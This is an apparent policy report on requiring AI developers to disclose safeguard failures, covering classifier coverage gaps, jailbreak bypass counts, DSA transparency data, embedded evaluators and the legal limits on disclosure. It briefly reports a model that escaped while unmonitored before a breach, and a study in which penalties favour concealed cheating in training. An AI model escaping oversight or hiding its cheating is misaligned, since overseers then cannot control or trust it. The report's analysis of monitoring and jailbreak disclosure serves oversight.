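Platforms must also submit a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database. The eight platforms sent 630 million records in six months. The standard template uses the same categories as the database, so outsiders can check one against the other at scale, which is probably the template's most useful change.

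For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service, the totals in Facebook's transparency report and its database records were within about 7% of each other. LinkedIn reported 4 million such actions but submitted only about 150,000 records. X reported 21 million and submitted no records of that kind. Trujillo and colleagues scored X's transparency report 4.67 out of 5, level with Facebook's and Instagram's, but gave its database records 1 out of 5, the lowest possible score. The problem was visible only because the database could be checked against the report.

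Some of the mismatch comes from unclear definitions. Maynard's *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6* reports that all 24 very large services it analyzed followed the template's instruction to include both human and automated decisions in their "own initiative" totals. The template is less clear about content that a user reported for breaking a platform's rules rather than the law. In the database, most services label nearly all their decisions as their own initiative, X labels all of its decisions as responses to some other notification, and Snapchat attributes 72% of its decisions to formal notices of illegal content. The same user complaint could therefore count in different categories on different platforms.

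Companies can correct their reports if they mark the new version and keep the old one public. Snap, which owns Snapchat, published its report on February 27 and replaced it on April 1, according to its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026). Trujillo and colleagues report 19.8 million actions that Snapchat took on its own initiative, while Maynard, using data from May, reports 11.3 million. The correction may explain the difference. Keeping both versions public at least lets readers see that a number has changed.

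In 2025, before the standard reports appeared, the Washington technology think tank ITIF argued in *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* that the DSA's transparency duties gave no meaningful insight into moderation decisions. This criticism now looks too harsh, since outsiders have used the data to find specific contradictions at named companies, but it is still roughly right about the error rates.

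### What the Act reveals about Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic and OpenAI also report under the DSA. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only those features of Claude.ai, its chatbot service, that fall within the Act. In its overview, Anthropic says the template is "not always suitable" for such a service. It also says that several classifiers can monitor a conversation at once, each for a specific type of harm, and that it compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. Anthropic put its data in a separate spreadsheet, and the overview contains no error rates, coverage or downtime for any of these systems.

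Almost all of that period falls within the feedback-platform gap, which Anthropic apparently hadn't yet found. The overview doesn't mention the gap and says that Anthropic detects violations "across user interactions in real-time". The contractors weren't using the service that the report covers. Even a perfect report would probably have missed the gap, because the DSA requires platforms to report how often automated moderation is wrong, and that error rate doesn't include content that went unchecked because a classifier wasn't running.

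Anthropic voluntarily publishes some worldwide figures that come closer to an error rate. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 bans overturned. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%, which suggests that Anthropic was banning more accounts by mistake or reviewing appeals more generously. These figures don't measure how many people Anthropic failed to stop, because those people have no reason to appeal.

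OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers more products: ChatGPT, its search feature, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora, but not the API. It has two sentences on automated tools, and the data is in the spreadsheets. It also warns that the data may not be comparable across services or reporting periods, although the template was mainly meant to allow comparison.

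In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). The designation will require OpenAI to report more often, every six months, and lets the Commission investigate the systems behind the service. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the Act's strictest tier and has until January 2027 to comply. Claude stays in the lower tier because Anthropic has calculated that its EU users number well below 45 million.

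The four rules differ most in who sees the data and how anyone could check it:

| Rule | Metric | Threshold | Audience | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU payment interfaces | Availability and performance | None; figures due every quarter | Public | Apps that use the interface notice outages |
| US telecom outages | User-minutes | 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes | FCC and Homeland Security | FCC staff analyze the reports |
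| Regulation SCI | Descriptions of events | Immediate notice unless the impact is minor; quarterly summary of minor disruptions and intrusions | SEC; members too for most larger events | Yearly review by objective personnel |
| Digital Services Act | Accuracy and error rate of automated moderation | None, but small companies are exempt and very large services report more | Public | Outsiders compare platforms' reports with the database of decisions |

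## Would mandatory reporting lead companies to game the numbers or stop looking?

Some companies would probably game the numbers or stop looking, at least with bypass counts, and much of this would be legal. YouTube's accuracy figure under the Digital Services Act looked excellent but meant little, apparently without anyone cheating. A developer that wanted a better figure would have more ways to get one.

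### Five ways to a better figure

A developer can immediately lower its count by narrowing its definition of a bypass, for example by no longer including partial answers. Apple made a similar change when it began reporting only "important" disengagements.

A company can also relabel a gap as an exemption. A manager who discovers that a vendor's requests have been skipping the classifier can approve the vendor retroactively, which returns reported coverage to 100%. A rule could prevent this by recognizing only exemptions approved and recorded before the traffic began.

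Adding harmless requests to the total lowers a bypass rate. Suppose a developer knows of 30 bypasses in 10 million requests, or 3 per million. It then starts using the same model to write email subject lines, which adds 20 million requests that don't interest attackers. The rate falls to 1 per million, though the number of known bypasses is still 30. This can happen simply because the business grew, without any intent to mislead.

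A developer can also report fewer bypasses by making its classifier stricter, even if that blocks many more legitimate requests. Suppose 100 of a service's 10,000 daily biology requests are malicious, and its classifier blocks 90 of them along with 1% of the 9,900 legitimate ones (99 requests). A stricter version blocks 96 malicious requests and 20% of the legitimate ones (1,980). The number of malicious requests that get through falls from 10 to 4, but the service blocks more than 300 additional legitimate requests for each additional malicious one. This is only partly gaming, since six fewer malicious requests get an answer. But the improvement may not last if the people who sent those six requests reword them and try again.

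The cheapest method is to search less. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 flagged conversations a month and confirm 40 bypasses. If the developer moves most of them to other work and the rest read 500, they will confirm about 10. Reported bypasses fall by 75%, although attackers are succeeding as often as before. (The fall will be smaller if the remaining reviewers start with the most suspicious cases.)

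### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 in connection with monetary policy. In its usual form, it holds that when people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. Bypass counts are vulnerable because they depend on several things besides safety:

Reported bypasses = attempts × success rate × share detected × share that meets the definition

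Suppose attackers try to bypass a safeguard 10,000 times and 10% of the attempts succeed. If the developer detects 20% of the successful bypasses, and the reporting definition covers half of those detected, it reports 100 bypasses. Halving any of these four factors cuts the reported figure to 50. A lower success rate means the safeguard is stronger, and fewer attempts may also be a real gain if bans have driven attackers away. Detecting fewer bypasses or narrowing the definition lowers the figure without making the public any safer.

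While the count is only an internal tool, the company has little reason to change the last two factors, so the count follows the success rate reasonably well. That changes once a regulator or a newspaper starts comparing companies by their counts. Halving the success rate might take months of research, but one staffing decision can halve detection. This can happen without anyone lying, because a manager who needs to cut a budget will find that cutting the review team does less damage than other cuts and makes the reported count look better.

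Coverage is harder to distort, because a developer that counts requests at the model's servers can't raise the figure by monitoring less. Separate figures for each route and a list of exemptions would reveal most other ways of distorting it.

### How a penalty changes the search

Suppose 1,000 bypasses occur at a company every quarter, and its current search finds 100 of them. Doubling the effort would find 200, so the company would report twice as many. Finding each 100 costs $200,000 in computing and staff time. Finding a bypass lets the company fix the weakness and ban the account. Say this is worth $5,000 for each of the first 100 bypasses and $3,000 for each of the next 100, which are less serious.

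The last three columns of the table give the company's net gain under different penalties.

| Search effort | Bypasses reported | No penalty | $2,000 per report | $4,000 per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Current | 100 | $300,000 | $100,000 | –$100,000 |
| Double | 200 | $400,000 | $0 | –$400,000 |

Without a penalty, the company does best by doubling its search. With a penalty of $2,000 per report, it does best by leaving the search as it is. At $4,000, it does best by not searching at all, so it reports none of the 1,000 bypasses that still occur.

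Losing a customer over a bad headline penalizes a company just as a fine does, so a regulator that publishes bypass counts by company imposes a penalty even if it doesn't mean to. The example leaves out conscience, professional pride and the fear of a real catastrophe, which all give companies reasons to keep searching. But any penalty above $1,000 per report makes the extra search unprofitable, and staff who want to do it would then have to argue against the company's financial interest.

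*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) finds a similar effect in a mathematical model of AI training. In the model, penalizing detected cheating can favor concealed cheating if the disadvantage of concealment is smaller than the penalty it avoids. The model doesn't cover companies and hasn't been tested on real training. Hochberg recommends that developers report to an outside body on incidents, their fixes and independent checks of those fixes.

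### Immunity in aviation

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System is meant to remove the penalty for reporting. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have used it to report near misses and their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds the system, but NASA receives the reports and removes identifying details before sharing them. The FAA first tried to collect the reports itself, but that worked less well because it was asking pilots to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses.

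A pilot who reports a violation within 10 days can avoid a fine or suspension only if the violation was inadvertent, it involved no crime or accident, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. Even then, the FAA can put the violation on record.

People have sent NASA more than two million reports. It's hard to say how many it would have received without offering immunity, because there is no comparison group of pilots who lacked it. But few people volunteer evidence against themselves without some protection. NASA warns users of the database that because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is. A rise might mean that there were more near misses, or just that pilots have become more willing to report them.

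Aviation's protection also goes to individuals, whose main reason to stay silent is often to keep their license. An AI company also has to consider its customers and investors, and immunity from fines wouldn't protect it from their reactions, so confidentiality may matter more to it than immunity. If a regulator did offer immunity, the aviation conditions would be a reasonable starting point. They would cover a developer that promptly reported a newly discovered jailbreak, but not one that knowingly left a gap open.

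### Payment penalties in hospitals

By contrast, in October 2008 Medicare, the US federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65, stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain infections that patients caught during their stay. These included bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins and urinary infections from bladder catheters.

Kawai and colleagues (2015) examined Medicare bills from 569 hospitals in California, Massachusetts and New York, and found that billing for the two infections dropped when the policy began. They warned that hospitals might have changed how they coded infections without reducing the number of patients who caught them.

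Lee and colleagues (2012, *New England Journal of Medicine*) used a better measure of real infections, the cases that infection-control staff at 398 hospitals counted under standard definitions, separately from billing. Infections had been falling for years before the policy, so the researchers tested whether the policy changed that trend and found no significant change. After adjusting for the trend, the ratio of the rate after the policy to the rate before it was 1.00 for the bloodstream infections and 1.03 for the urinary ones. The ratio for pneumonia from ventilators, which the policy did not target, was 0.99.

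This penalty was too small to show that penalties can't work. Meddings and colleagues (2012) found that in Michigan in 2009, the rule on catheter-related urinary infections reduced payment for only 25 of 781,343 hospital stays, so it was unlikely to make a hospital reorganize its wards. The number was low partly because hospitals usually billed these cases as ordinary urinary infections, without mentioning a catheter, much as a company might relabel a gap in its safeguards as an exemption.

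A later Medicare program had more force. Since October 2014, it has cut payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores on infections and other complications. Rajaram and colleagues (2015) rated hospitals on features associated with good care, such as accreditations and advanced services. In its first year, the program penalized 67% of the hospitals with the highest rating and 13% of those with the lowest, although the highly rated group did better on most other published measures of quality. Their patients were probably sicker, which would explain some of the difference. But good hospitals may also find more complications because they look harder for them, in which case the program partly penalized them for looking.

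Voluntary reports leave out many events even when there is no payment penalty. According to a 2000 medical review cited by Hochberg, 50% to 96% of adverse events went unreported.

### Making silence cost more than bad news

The obvious remedy is to punish a company more for hiding a bypass than for having one. If a report costs the company $2,000 and the regulator has a 5% chance of discovering a hidden bypass, the fine for hiding it must exceed $40,000 for reporting to be cheaper on average. With a fine of $1 million, the maximum for a violation of California's SB 53, any chance of discovery above 0.2% would be enough.

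But a fine for concealment works only for bypasses the company knows about. A company that has stopped searching has nothing to hide, so the fine gives it no reason to start again, and a large fine could discourage borderline investigations. The problem is smaller for gaps in safeguard coverage, since a regulator can require the developer to compare its serving logs with its classifier logs every quarter and treat failure to do so as a violation.

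Developers could also report how hard they searched. In the reviewer example, 40 bypasses from 2,000 conversations and 10 from 500 are both 2%, so a reader who saw all four numbers would know that the rate had not improved. Developers could game this measure too, for example by assigning reviewers to conversations that are almost certainly innocent. The share of known bad cases that a developer's search catches would be harder to inflate, provided an outsider chose the cases.

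Independent tests can also reverse the incentive. Suppose the company in the table still faces $2,000 per report, but government testers secretly carry out 50 bypasses each quarter and fine it for each one it misses. These tests don't count as reports. With its current search, the company notices 10% of bypasses, so it misses 45 of the 50. Doubling its effort would reduce the misses to 40 but lower its net gain by $100,000, so a fine above $20,000 per missed test would make the extra effort worthwhile again. With only 50 tests, luck would affect the result, so a regulator would do better to average several quarters.

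Whistleblowers are most useful against deliberate misreporting, because someone on the staff usually knows about it. California protects employees who reveal that a company failed to report a critical safety incident or to follow its own safety framework, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI. If the law also required a coverage figure, an employee who revealed a false one would get the same protection. Currently, an employee who finds a gap in coverage that caused no harm has to work out whether the company promised in its framework that there would be no such gaps.

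The protection has large gaps. According to LawAI, it generally doesn't cover contractors or outside companies that evaluate models. The vendors' workers on Anthropic's feedback platforms therefore probably wouldn't have been protected, though they were well placed to notice the model answering questions it should have refused. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, which is 1% of the maximum for other violations. An employee can also sue for damages, which may worry a company more.

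### Evaluators working inside the companies

Someone still has to check the reported numbers, and a few outside evaluators have recently begun working inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA that the team gets company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

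Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Two publications from November 5 show how this works in practice. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how far AI is speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the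 models of mid-July posed low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Redaction evidently didn't stop METR from disagreeing in public, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Safeguard figures should need less redaction, because a coverage percentage reveals very little to a competitor. Total traffic may be commercially sensitive, but an evaluator could check it privately and publish only the percentage. The evaluator would also need to disclose whether the traffic being counted had changed, because readers couldn't otherwise tell if harmless traffic had improved the figure.

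OpenAI named four evaluators in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms are tighter and vary a good deal:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six staff for four months; restrictions on using conversations with employees |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
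| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, then probably a test of its monitors | Access limited to the selected run in the first phase |
| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, likewise called its access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access.

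Some of the other terms are good. Transluce isn't taking payment for the pilot, will publish which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo says in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the pilot's limits publicly as essential. Apollo has already used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could prevent a definite conclusion.

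Apollo's restriction on conversations could make gaps much harder to report. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a classifier has been off for one cloud partner since August. Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo might be able to confirm it in an afternoon with the serving logs, but without them it could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something an employee said.

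None of the four is assigned to check how much customer traffic OpenAI's safeguards cover. According to OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the initial focus is on models "during training and internal use". METR's planned test of the monitors comes closest. METR reports on its website that in a similar test, one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Checking coverage would take less skill but require access to different records.

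An evaluator may also be able to compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An evaluator who saw the logs at all four could apply one definition of coverage and notice if one company's exemptions were ten times larger than the others'.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. That is a fair criticism of claims like "catastrophic risk is low". It applies much less to a claim that a bioweapon classifier checked 99.9% of the answered requests on every route last quarter, which an evaluator with the logs could show to be false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes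 building evaluations around this kind of test, in which outsiders try to confirm or refute a developer's stated safety claims. Requiring companies to report a coverage figure would give those outsiders a first claim to test.

All of this access depends on the companies' consent. Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but a bank can't end its examiners' access, and the inspectors at US nuclear plants work for the agency that licenses the reactors. An AI developer that disliked what its evaluators found could decline to renew the agreement.

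## Would disclosure help attackers, and what else would it cost?

A safeguard report could help attackers if it described a weakness that hadn't been fixed. Some dangerous people would read it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. A disclosure rule would also expose developers to lawsuits, face a free-speech challenge in the US, cost money and put some users' privacy at risk.

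### What an attacker could use

The details most worth hiding are whether a gap currently exists, where it is, and the wording of any working jailbreak. If attackers knew that a vendor's platform had no bioweapon classifier, they would only need an account there. They would learn much less from knowing that a company's classifiers covered 97% of requests last spring. If a fault let 3% of requests skip the classifier at random, someone who kept repeating a forbidden question would get past it after about 33 tries on average, whether or not they had seen the figure. Seeing it might encourage them to keep trying, but they would also risk a ban.

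The breakdown most useful to a regulator is also the most useful to an attacker. A table listing 0% for Anthropic's feedback platforms would have shown attackers which platforms to use. Delaying publication solves most of this problem. Anthropic would have seen the 0% while compiling the table and could have fixed the flag before publishing the table. Anthropic actually published the size and cause of the gap four months after closing it, when attackers could no longer use it.

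The software industry has long used delayed disclosure. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a US coordination center, has taken reports of software flaws, arranged fixes with the affected companies, and helped publish advisories afterwards. Researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company fixed it, but could warn other affected parties privately. An advisory usually contains much more detail about a weakness than a quarterly rate of safeguard bypasses or outages would, so publishing that rate after a delay is a modest request by comparison.

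A jailbreak can be harder to fix than a software flaw, because a small change in wording may make it work again. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, citing methods that let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If Google is right about even some jailbreaks, publishing how those jailbreaks work after a few months would be dangerous, but publishing a count would still be fairly safe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret and have an independent clearinghouse publish the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and the time taken to fix them.

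Developers' redactions fit this division between methods and counts. OpenAI's public safeguards chapter omits details that attackers could use, and the company's terms for embedded assessors provide for "responsible disclosure periods". These are reasonable ways to protect a method, but they don't justify hiding the number of incidents. A company that has to withhold every detail of an incident can usually still include it in a total.

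Too much secrecy also creates security risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn about what happens when companies mistreat people who report flaws, citing a researcher who publicly disclosed six Microsoft vulnerabilities. Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid reporting channels.

Confidential reports have a different weakness, because a regulator's file of open gaps at every major developer would be an attractive target for hackers. The FCC keeps phone outage reports confidential for similar reasons, but confidentiality doesn't help if someone steals the file. A regulator can reduce the damage by collecting only what it needs, such as the fact that a jailbreak exists, how serious it is and when the developer fixed it. It rarely needs the prompt itself.

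### Lawsuits and headlines

A candid report could become evidence in court. To win a negligence case, someone harmed in an AI-assisted attack would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A report that the classifier had missed a tenth of its traffic for three months would help show this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a 2024 warning from legal scholars that companies may avoid documenting risks because a record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the same fear leads some companies to ignore jailbreak reports.

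Developers care about liability. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and its spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI retreated after a public backlash.

When reporting is voluntary, a company can protect itself by never creating the record. A mandatory rule would remove that option for coverage figures, because failing to produce the record would be a violation. Records can also help a company defend itself. If a developer found a gap within two days and closed it on the third, its records are good evidence that it took care. A developer that reports the same gap every quarter without fixing it faces the most legal risk, and that risk is probably deserved.

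Under the main US securities-fraud rule, investors who sue over a misleading statement generally have to show that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. An accurate coverage figure therefore carries little risk by itself, though it may expose an earlier exaggeration. If a company had told investors that its classifiers ran on all traffic and later reported 97%, any lawsuit would be about the first statement.

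Lawmakers could encourage honest reporting by barring plaintiffs from using submitted reports as evidence. Victims would then lose what might be the clearest account of the failure. They could still demand the underlying logs, unless the company had deleted them before the case began. A narrow protection would therefore cover only the report and require the company to keep the logs. Full immunity for anything reported would hurt victims much more, because a developer could knowingly leave a gap open, report it every quarter and owe them nothing.

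A common rule would keep the most candid developer from getting all the press attention, because every competitor would have to publish the same coverage statistic. It wouldn't stop a company from grading a successful jailbreak as minor to protect its reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal a grade to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to include each override in its published statistics.

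At least one leading developer accepts the need for openness in principle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls transparency about specific risks, incidents and safeguards "necessary, but not sufficient". A blanket objection to publishing failure rates would therefore be awkward for OpenAI, though the statement isn't a promise to publish them.

### Can the government make a company publish its failures?

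In the US, a law that makes a company publish information regulates its speech, so the company can challenge the law under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

- *Strict scrutiny* is the default when the government tells someone what to say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
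- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and can't be more extensive than necessary.
- *Zauderer review*, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Most disclosure laws survive it.

The result often depends on which test the court chooses, as it did for California's AB 587. The law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled six kinds of content, including hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference. They also had to report how many posts they had flagged in each category and how many of those they had acted on. The maximum fine was $15,000 per violation per day.

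X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued and won in September 2024 at the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2024) reasoned that the law would make companies describe their practices in the state's terms and reveal their opinions on contentious subjects. The opinion concluded that this wasn't commercial speech, so strict scrutiny applied, and that the law probably failed that test because California could have informed consumers with a narrower requirement. The parties later settled. The final judgment in March 2025 permanently blocked the challenged provisions, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

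The blocked provisions included simple counts, but those counts depended on the disputed categories, so the ruling may be less of an obstacle to requiring a bypass rate than it first appears. Smith distinguished AB 587 from a Texas law that required "high-level statistics" about moderation from platforms without mentioning controversial topics. He didn't decide whether requiring such statistics would be lawful in California.

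The closest AI case, over California's AB 2013, is still undecided. The law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing it. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the Zauderer test, which the Supreme Court has rarely used outside misleading advertising. He also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, for instance by showing that the summaries were little use to consumers.

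xAI appealed. In its reply, California called the required disclosures "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes a supporting brief, which argues for a relaxed test when a law helps accurate product information reach the public. The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

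A ruling on California's climate laws gives a better idea of how a safeguard rule might fare in court. On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the state can probably require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court considered these disclosures factual and compared them to "product warnings in capital markets". It applied intermediate scrutiny and left the requirement in force.

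The court thought two other requirements were probably unconstitutional. One would make companies report emissions by suppliers, customers and others in their value chains. Companies would have to collect this data from third parties or estimate it from industry averages, and the court doubted that the results would be accurate enough. The other would make companies publish assessments of climate-related financial risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court distinguished these assessments from records of past operations because the assessments require predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

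If other judges follow the same reasoning, the likely results for a safeguard report are:

| Required disclosure | Closest precedent | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and downtime of the developer's own safeguards | A company's own emissions | Good |
| A developer's estimate of coverage on another company's cloud | Emissions in the value chain | Doubtful |
| An assessment of how much risk a gap created | Climate-risk assessments | Doubtful |
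| Bypass counts for hate speech or disinformation | AB 587 | Poor |

If each cloud company reported its own counts, the figures would describe its own operations, which would avoid the problem in the second row.

Bypass counts for weapons are harder to classify. Few people would dispute that instructions for a nerve agent are harmful, but someone still has to decide which borderline answers count. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a law on children's online safety partly because it made companies "opine" on harmful content. Courts have also struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A rule would be more likely to survive in court if it counted answers that the developer's own policy forbids. It could still fail, since AB 587 also asked only about companies' existing policies, but its subjects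 were far more political.

A state would also need evidence that the disclosure achieves something. In the climate case, the court credited studies finding that mandatory reporting of a company's own emissions and energy use reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%. No state could offer a similar study of safeguard reporting, because no current AI law requires these figures. A state would have to rely more on the information's value to customers and investors. The court rejected California's separate argument that its climate law would prevent misleading claims, because the state hadn't shown that such claims were routine. One inaccurate risk report from Anthropic probably wouldn't show that misleading claims are routine among AI companies.

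The climate ruling is only preliminary, and the panel's split makes further review likely. A lower court must also decide whether the valid parts of the emissions law can survive without the invalid part. If not, companies could escape reporting even their own emissions. A legislature that wanted coverage figures would be wise to require them in a separate section that could stand if a court struck down the riskier requirements.

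### The cost of monitoring and the cost of reporting

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring has also covered all of Astra's tool use since August 7, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

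Both articles slightly overstate the cost of monitoring by describing it as a fifth of the machines. If the monitored work takes 100 units of computing, monitoring it takes another 20, which is a sixth of the total. Work that OpenAI doesn't monitor adds nothing to this cost. OpenAI also has to pay for staff to be available at all hours, because it halts the process if its teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers.

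This burden comes from the safeguard itself, and OpenAI has to bear it whether or not anyone requires a report. OpenAI also had a strong reason to accept it. According to The Next Web, monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped before the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

Reporting coverage should cost far less. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a month and keeps two 200-byte records of each, one from the model's servers and one from the classifier. Storing those 400 gigabytes would cost about $8 a month at two cents per gigabyte. The main expense would be staff. If preparing and checking the reports took five engineers at $400,000 a year each, they would cost $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, California's threshold for a large developer, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic.

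Bypass counts cost more because people have to read conversations. In the earlier example with 100,000 false alarms, reviewers needed more than 8,000 hours, which would cost over $800,000 at $100 an hour. A second automated check would reduce the bill to about $9,000.

Reporting could also push developers to spend more on the safeguards themselves. If full monitoring adds 20% to computing costs, checking a random 1% of traffic adds about 0.2%. A company embarrassed to publish "1%" might decide to check everything, at a hundred times the cost. That could be worthwhile for agents with access to sensitive systems, but it would be wasteful for a tool that writes email subject lines. The company might also switch to a cheaper, weaker monitor to afford full coverage, which would improve its published figure but make its detection worse.

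### Whose conversations would reviewers read?

Measuring coverage raises few privacy problems, because a developer can match request IDs without keeping what anyone wrote. Estimating bypasses is more intrusive, because reviewers have to read users' exchanges. In the earlier example, even with the second automated check, they would read about 1,000 innocent exchanges to confirm 81 bypasses. Some of those exchanges might come from people asking about an illness or a poisoning in the family, since medical questions can resemble questions about dangerous biology.

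A reporting duty could also encourage developers to store conversations longer, since short retention limits how far back they can search. Extending retention from 30 days to 90 would roughly triple the number of conversations that a hacker could steal or a court could order the developer to produce. If the rule required developers to search every customer's past conversations, it would conflict with contracts that forbid storing them.

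Developers can avoid some of the privacy loss by checking conversations as they happen and keeping only the result, which leaves no conversations to search later. Test attacks protect privacy better, because the testers write the conversations themselves. A regulator could calculate its bypass rate from those tests and require developers to report real bypasses only when their normal misuse reviews find them.

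It is harder to check a developer's decisions while protecting users' privacy. If a company dismissed thousands of suspected bypasses as minor, someone outside it should read a sample, but many users would object to government officials reading their chats. An independent auditor could read the sample on the company's premises, with names removed, and give the regulator only the error rate. Even without names, a published total could reveal how much a hospital used the model if that hospital accounted for all the exempt traffic on one route, so the public version would have to merge such small groups with others.

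## What form could a requirement take?

Lawmakers who want more information about failing safeguards could choose from five designs, or combine several of them:

- *No new duty*: developers report what current law requires and volunteer the rest.
- *A wider incident duty*: developers also report serious safeguard failures that harmed nobody.
- *Confidential indicators*: developers send a regulator set figures at fixed intervals.
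- *Public indicators*: developers or an independent body publish such figures.
- *Outside tests*: a regulator or an independent body attacks the safeguards and reports the results.

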